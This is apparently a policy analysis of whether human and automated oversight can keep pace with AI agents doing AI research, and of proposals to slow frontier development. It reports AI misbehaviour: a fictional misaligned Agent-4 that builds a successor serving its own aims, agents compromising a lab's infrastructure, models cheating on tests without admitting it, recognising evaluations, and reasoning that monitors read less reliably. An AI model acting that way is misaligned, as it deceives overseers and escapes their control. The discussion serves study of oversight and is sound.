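Few companies would accept the middle columns, where more than half of the unseen results are bad. The last two columns are much more tempting, because halving the checks doubles the speed and leaves only one result in twenty faulty. Better agents can therefore lead to weaker oversight. But research builds on earlier results, and if a conclusion depends on 20 of them, each with a 5 percent chance of being faulty, the chance that all 20 are sound is only 36 percent.

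A sensible company would focus its checks on results that could trigger an expensive training run, rather than sampling at random, and would approve a chart for an internal meeting with little scrutiny. That helps a lot if someone can tell in advance which results matter.

The volume of work already makes it hard for people to review everything. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their usable output. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reported that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure.

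For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day. If each agent-workday produced as much to check as a day of human work, and reviewing it took a tenth as long as doing it, the researcher would spend 6.4 hours of an eight-hour day reviewing. The real burden must be lighter, since agents spend much of their time monitoring training runs or making attempts that nobody keeps. But after another 11-fold increase, by the same calculation, each working day would bring nearly nine days of review. Other software would then have to do most of the checking, or much of the work would go unchecked.

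### How forecasts treat oversight

*AI 2027* describes a company that reaches this point. In June 2027 the fictional OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. Its human researchers still contribute ideas, and research would run at half the speed without them, but they spend most of their time trying to follow what the AIs have done. Weaker AI systems monitor Agent-3, because people could read only a small part of what it writes. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If OpenBrain stopped for a month to review the work, it would forgo more than four years' worth of progress.

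Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Evidence of this emerges, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to pause. The story then splits into two endings:

- In the race ending, as Kokotajlo and colleagues tell it, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's own aims, and humanity eventually dies out.
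- In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) adds that outside researchers join the work and that the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, but it answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials.

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. In both, oversight affects the outcome more than the date. Before the vote, poor oversight barely slows OpenBrain, because the company uses work its staff no longer understand. The slowdown ending also requires the warning to come in time and OpenBrain's lead to be large enough to allow a delay. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world with two strong rivals only a month behind, where a long pause would be much harder to justify to investors or officials.

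The group's numerical forecasts contain less about oversight. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the authors hadn't thought much about this and that some were assuming the opposite. The forecasts are now conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, which presumably also excludes a company holding a model back for more testing. This condition does not exclude everyday review, because the uplift figures behind the forecasts come from staff who already spend time checking agents' work. Extending the uplift trend therefore assumes that checking will not limit progress more than it has so far.

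The Automated Coder milestone also requires a lot of trust, because a company willing to lose its software engineers must be willing to run code that no engineer has read. Agents could have the necessary skill and still miss the milestone because managers are afraid to rely on them.

In the same update, Halstead also suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could hold back the Automated Coder, because agents might write excellent code but judge evidence badly or pursue the wrong goal. Halstead notes that such faults have already limited uplift, so the trend should reflect them. But the trend would slow if trustworthiness improved more slowly than technical skill and neither could make up for a lack of the other.

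The formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights and ρ = −1, can illustrate how trustworthiness limits useful output. If technical skill rises tenfold and trustworthiness only doubles, useful output rises 3.3-fold. With the same doubling of trustworthiness, even unlimited skill would raise output only fourfold. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent, though other unknowns also contributed to that adjustment.

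Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and think the work this takes is one reason adoption will be gradual. In a set of slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having a person approve every action would lose most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods such as audits, automatic fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions it needs.

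Their view fits a hospital or a bank, which buys AI from someone else and can refuse a product it doesn't trust. It fits an AI company's own research less well, because the company is its own customer and no outside buyer will reject the work if its managers decide to accept the risk.

### Reasons to think checking can keep up

AI can do much of the checking. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave far more complete records than people do, and that constant monitoring, which employees would not tolerate, is practical for software agents. Automating routine work could also give researchers more time for oversight, though a company might use that time to speed up development instead.

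Automated monitoring can take about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it checks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report. On a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the agents' useful work by about a sixth. If capacity to run agents kept growing at its recent rate of 4.6-fold a year, six weeks of growth would make up the loss, so this much monitoring hardly affects the forecast dates.

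People may not need to follow every detail of an AI agent's work. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces, yet compilers let them build much larger programs that still do roughly what they want. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that AI tools could improve control. But programmers can ignore those instructions because compiler errors are rare, and nobody can yet say the same about the errors of agents doing research.

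Companies also have selfish reasons to care about oversight, since bad research wastes chips. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September.

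OpenAI has also become more cautious in its ambitions. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June OpenAI's leaders described AI doing a significant part of the company's research alongside its staff by March 2028. A few months earlier, they had aimed for an AI that could conduct research on its own.

Stronger controls on one model don't necessarily slow a company's research overall. In August, OpenAI restricted work on the Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent.

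### Reasons to think it will fall behind

Work that needs checking is growing much faster than the number of people who could check it. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents 11-fold in five months, while the company's safety work grew 77 percent in eight months, and much of that safety work is research rather than review. Automated monitors can cover the growing amount of work, but people still have to understand what the monitors report.

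That understanding may also decline. Researchers who no longer write code can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and Chan and colleagues add that fast progress may push people into careless decisions. A company that needs fewer researchers may employ fewer potential reviewers. Each decision could also matter more, because the next model might be a much larger advance than a new model is today.

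Competition makes these problems worse, because a company that values its agents highly will be reluctant to hold them back for long while its rivals keep using theirs. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because success is harder to measure. Researchers can test whether a training method lowers the loss, but a model that seems well behaved may only be hiding its misbehaviour. OpenAI is trying to automate pretraining research, but in his November post for the company, its chief scientist, Pachocki, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough for pretraining research to accelerate as much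 as it could.

### The evidence on monitoring

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. The report found that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on features that future systems may not have, such as reasoning in text that people can read. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, together with safeguards that block or reverse them, would be enough to prevent harm.

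Seven months later the outlook was worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these features, which AISI had tracked in its pre-release tests of new models, are weakening, some faster than expected. For comparison, METR found in August 2025 that models from three leading companies all struggled to evade monitors.

Tests before release are becoming less informative too. If a model can distinguish a test from real work, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave at work. In November 2026, METR published a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently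 than its researchers believe.

National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports that in a July study of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat and that models did not reliably admit it afterwards. To the best of AISI's knowledge, it caught every attempt, but this is limited reassurance because it could not count any attempts it missed. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research, which is also the work people would most like to hand to agents if oversight is falling behind.

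OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was a less dependable guide to what it was doing. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 incidents with an old model and raises 40 warnings with a new one. The new model may have caused 50 incidents, with the monitor still detecting 80 percent, or 100 incidents, with the monitor detecting 40 percent. OpenAI says its findings don't mean that Astra routinely deceives users, and it is looking into other ways to monitor models.

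Monitoring seems able to keep up with the amount of work agents do, since companies can pay for more monitoring. The evidence that it can keep up with agents' growing ability is much weaker, and most of the evidence from the past year is against this.

### If companies wait until they trust the work

Suppose companies use only work that people have checked. In the example above, a 20x uplift then requires review and failures together to take no more than 5 percent of the original time, say 2.5 percent each. If review now takes 10 percent, that share has to halve twice. If it halves every year from August 2026, and the agents become reliable enough in the meantime, the Automated Coder could arrive in August 2028, three months later than in Kokotajlo's simple calculation. If each halving takes two years, the Automated Coder could arrive in August 2030. If review never gets faster, the Automated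 Coder doesn't arrive at all.

AI progress could still speed up a great deal. If reviewing a task takes 10 percent of the time a researcher would need to do it, and agents never fail, researchers would work ten times as fast. Under the earlier assumptions about compute and labour, AI progress would then be about 2.1 times as fast. Cutting review to 5 percent would double researchers' speed but raise the pace of progress only to about 2.7 times, because experiments would still need chips. Skimping on review therefore gains a company much less than the speedups for single tasks suggest.

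### If companies use it anyway

A company that wants to move fast often still has reason to guard against ordinary mistakes. Suppose skipping a week of checks creates a 10 percent chance of ruining a two-month training run. The expected loss is six days, so skipping the checks saves only about one day on average, even before counting the cost of the chips. A company that learns this from a few failed runs will probably check more carefully without outside pressure.

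That incentive is much weaker for faults that don't hurt performance. A model that does excellent research while pursuing the wrong goal doesn't ruin training runs, so its developer may see only faster progress. The fault could also spread to later models, since companies increasingly use one model to build and monitor the next. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to align its successor after tests of Agent-3's own alignment are inconclusive.

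The main weakness in the argument that firms will not use work they cannot trust is that they may trust work they shouldn't. Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how well their oversight works by rechecking AI-generated work and counting the errors that reviewers missed. Of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, they expect this one to take the most effort.

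## Proposals to slow development and their effect on the dates

If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, people have only a year or two to improve their methods of checking that research, and some of those methods are getting worse. Many people who expect early dates therefore want to delay them through what they call pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development so that oversight can improve before AI builds its own successors.

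Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The researcher Paul Christiano went further after METR's report on Anthropic. According to thezvi, he thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

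Companies could slow down without a law, but none wants to go first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Most proposals therefore rely on a government, or on an agreement that binds several companies.

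### What each proposal would restrict

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter did not propose any specific limits, but others soon did.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week later, recommends aggressive pacing from roughly the Automated Coder onwards. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. An auditor would not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company gains little from capabilities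 research it must share with competitors. An alternative rule would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government power to block dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

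Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a limit, measured partly by pretraining loss, and not go past it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. They might do this by developing a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

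| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | Nothing yet | The American government, with other countries |
| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | Roughly the Automated Coder | Research compute, or the age of models used in research | The American government, with auditors inside companies |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger frontier model | Use of that model in capabilities research | A qualified agency |
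| Amodei's power to block | A capability threshold reached without matching safety and security | Training, internal use or release | The American government |
| OpenAI's loss limit | An agreed loss, alongside other measurements | Development beyond that point | Developers, through an industry standard |
| Plan A | A treaty, then AI at the level of top experts | Frontier development for five years | Both governments, by counting chips and auditing data centres |

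None of these proposals is law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could pass a bill, but the White House may not welcome it.

### Why a six-week delay moves the dates by days

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

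The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff are still looking for better methods with the help of existing models, and the January run can use whatever they find, along with any chips that arrive in the meantime. The main loss is that researchers get the new model's help six weeks later. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 is equivalent to doing research 5 to 7 percent more slowly for six weeks. The delay also applies only to Anthropic.

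WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a milestone.

A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would postpone SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence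 by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37.

The total delay can be longer than the wait because the losses from each generation add up. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the previous generation make only 30 days' worth of progress at the new speed, so they lose 30 days. Over four generations, they lose 120 days.

Gould and Bostock point out that four months is still far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. A two-month delay to SAR is also small compared with the uncertainty about when it will arrive, since the AI Futures Project's November estimates span more than a year. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the rule takes effect in January 2027.

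### How growing compute weakens a pause

A longer delay probably requires a treaty, and each side would need time to respond if the other cheated. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how that time changes during a pause. In the model, capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and the leading country advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the country's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share spent on capabilities research, normally half. φ(F) is how productive research is with AI at level F, and it rises tenfold between the two milestones. ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months.

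The follower starts six months behind and advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The last term represents methods that spread from the leader to the follower. They close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and account for 81 percent of the follower's early progress. If the leader stops, the contribution of these methods shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

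A third equation gives the risk of catastrophe at each moment:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of running AI at the current level, and the k term is the danger of advancing quickly to a new one. S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level by almost two thirds, so a pause can help even if development later resumes at full speed.

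Gan took the main targets from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. These targets are judgments. Because the 81 percent share results from them, it is not independent evidence that the follower depends on the leader.

If both countries pause, their capabilities stay fixed but their compute keeps growing. After two years each has 16 times the compute, which makes the follower's own research four times as fast. If the follower then cheats, it catches up in less than half the original time. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster.

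| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The detection rates come from a game in which each country chooses whether to cheat. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. If the chance of that is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. But monitoring costs money, and above a rate of 0.056 it costs more than either country gains from restraint. The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months.

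That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the pause also commits both countries to equal, verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months. But if the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and at the standard monitoring cost no agreement is possible. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. A government might also reject a system that lets 68 percent of attempted breakouts succeed, even if stopping the rest is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average.

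The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the date, because more compute always helps a cheater catch up faster. Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on chips. If the treaty froze both countries' compute, the time to respond would not shrink.

#### The jump after a pause

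Compute growth during a pause also makes progress faster afterward. By Gan's equations, a leader that pauses for a year at the Automated Coder restarts with four times the compute and reaches TED-AI in 11.2 months instead of 18, so the pause delays TED-AI by only about five months. After a five-year pause, the same progress would take about one month.

The AI Futures Project calls such idle compute "dry tinder". Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction" partly for this reason, but the group considers such measures less important for a short domestic slowdown. Gan's equations suggest that even one year of stockpiling matters if companies then return to full speed. A rule limiting research compute after the restart would prevent most of the jump.

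### Which link each restriction acts on

Restricting compute affects the early links, from computing power to better models, and also leaves less compute for the experiments that speed up research. It slows progress even if AI contributes nothing to research, but diminishing returns reduce the effect. With Gan's exponent, a tenfold cut in the research share, from 50 to 5 percent, slows progress only about threefold. Keeping the share fixed also adds most of the extra time while capabilities are still fairly low. The AI Futures Project sees this as a drawback because it thinks time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety.

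Restricting the use of AI in research targets the step from capable agents to automated research. A waiting period for such use has little effect while agents contribute little to research, but a much larger one if each new model greatly speeds up development of the next. To enforce it, auditors must decide which uses of a model count as capabilities research, which is harder than measuring how much compute a company rents to customers.

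Delaying a model's release mainly slows the spread of AI through the economy. The developer can keep using the model to build its successor, so research dates hardly change. The delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen. A waiting period before the developer can use a model to build the next one can narrow that gap, because customers may get the model during the wait.

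A limit on pretraining loss acts on the link between compute and capability, but it misses gains from later training, such as the improvement from GPT-4o to o1. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and that losses are difficult to compare between companies, so the proposal includes other measurements.

Gan also compares domestic rules for the case where a foreign rival keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens once one country reaches TED-AI.

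| Leader's policy | The first arrival ends the danger from both | The rival's takeoff continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

Under the first assumption, using older models is worse than racing because it slows the leader late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late therefore makes most sense when rivals slow down too. Under the second assumption, using older models does slightly better than racing, but no policy helps much. The percentages are only as reliable as the assumed 75 percent risk, but the comparison still shows that a rule can make one company safer while making the world more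 dangerous.

### Rivals and China

The most common objection to slowing development is that China would take the lead. President Trump has dismissed the risks, saying they "won't happen," and insisted on keeping America's lead, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China. Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, but would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese labs could not learn from the American models. Those labs train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and buy training material more cheaply once it is no longer new. The leading American labs also have about 16 times as much compute. Waiting longer to release models might preserve the American lead by giving Chinese labs less to copy.

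This is a good argument for a slowdown of months but not of many years. The lead also appears to be smaller in coding, the skill most useful for automating research. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after a complete American halt. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he would pause research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, and no measurement yet settles that.

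### Verification, capture and antitrust

Outsiders cannot easily check a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date and that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work under its 14-day rule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which is some evidence that the delay is real because a false statement there carries legal risk.

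The main proposed remedy is to place evaluators inside companies. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A company could also evade compute limits by paying an outside firm to produce training data and counting the computing as customer use, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data.

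Critics also suspect that the largest companies want rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). After Amodei's November essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar charge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his further complaint that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator itself in check.

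Albergotti thinks Anthropic's fears are sincere, but a sincere company can still benefit from rules it helped to write, so the details of a law matter more than the company's sincerity. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm. An incumbent seeking protection would not normally request either. A fixed compute share also gives officials less room to favour one company than a subjective risk score would.

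Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. OpenAI's loss limit appears most vulnerable to a legal challenge, since it depends on developers committing to it together. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying a law.

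### Lost benefits and a distant threat

Slowing frontier development would delay any benefits that better models could bring to medicine and science. Supporters of a slowdown reply that existing models would stay in use. Albergotti, in *View*, argues that today's models could drive years of economic growth as more data centres come online, but says a treaty like Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale". The supporters' reply is convincing for ordinary business software, where most firms have barely begun to adapt, but weaker for diseases that only a more capable model could help to cure.

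Others doubt that the danger is near enough to justify slowing development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated research. But they are less sure how much this will speed up AI or create severe risks, and they are not sure that pacing development would do more good than harm. They recommend preparing now, for example by developing verification technology and deciding which capabilities would justify action.

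This doubt matters more for some restrictions than for others. A waiting period is a small sacrifice if AI barely speeds up research, because using the previous model makes little difference. Moving 95 percent of compute away from capabilities research is a large sacrifice whether or not the threat is near, so it needs much stronger evidence before it begins.
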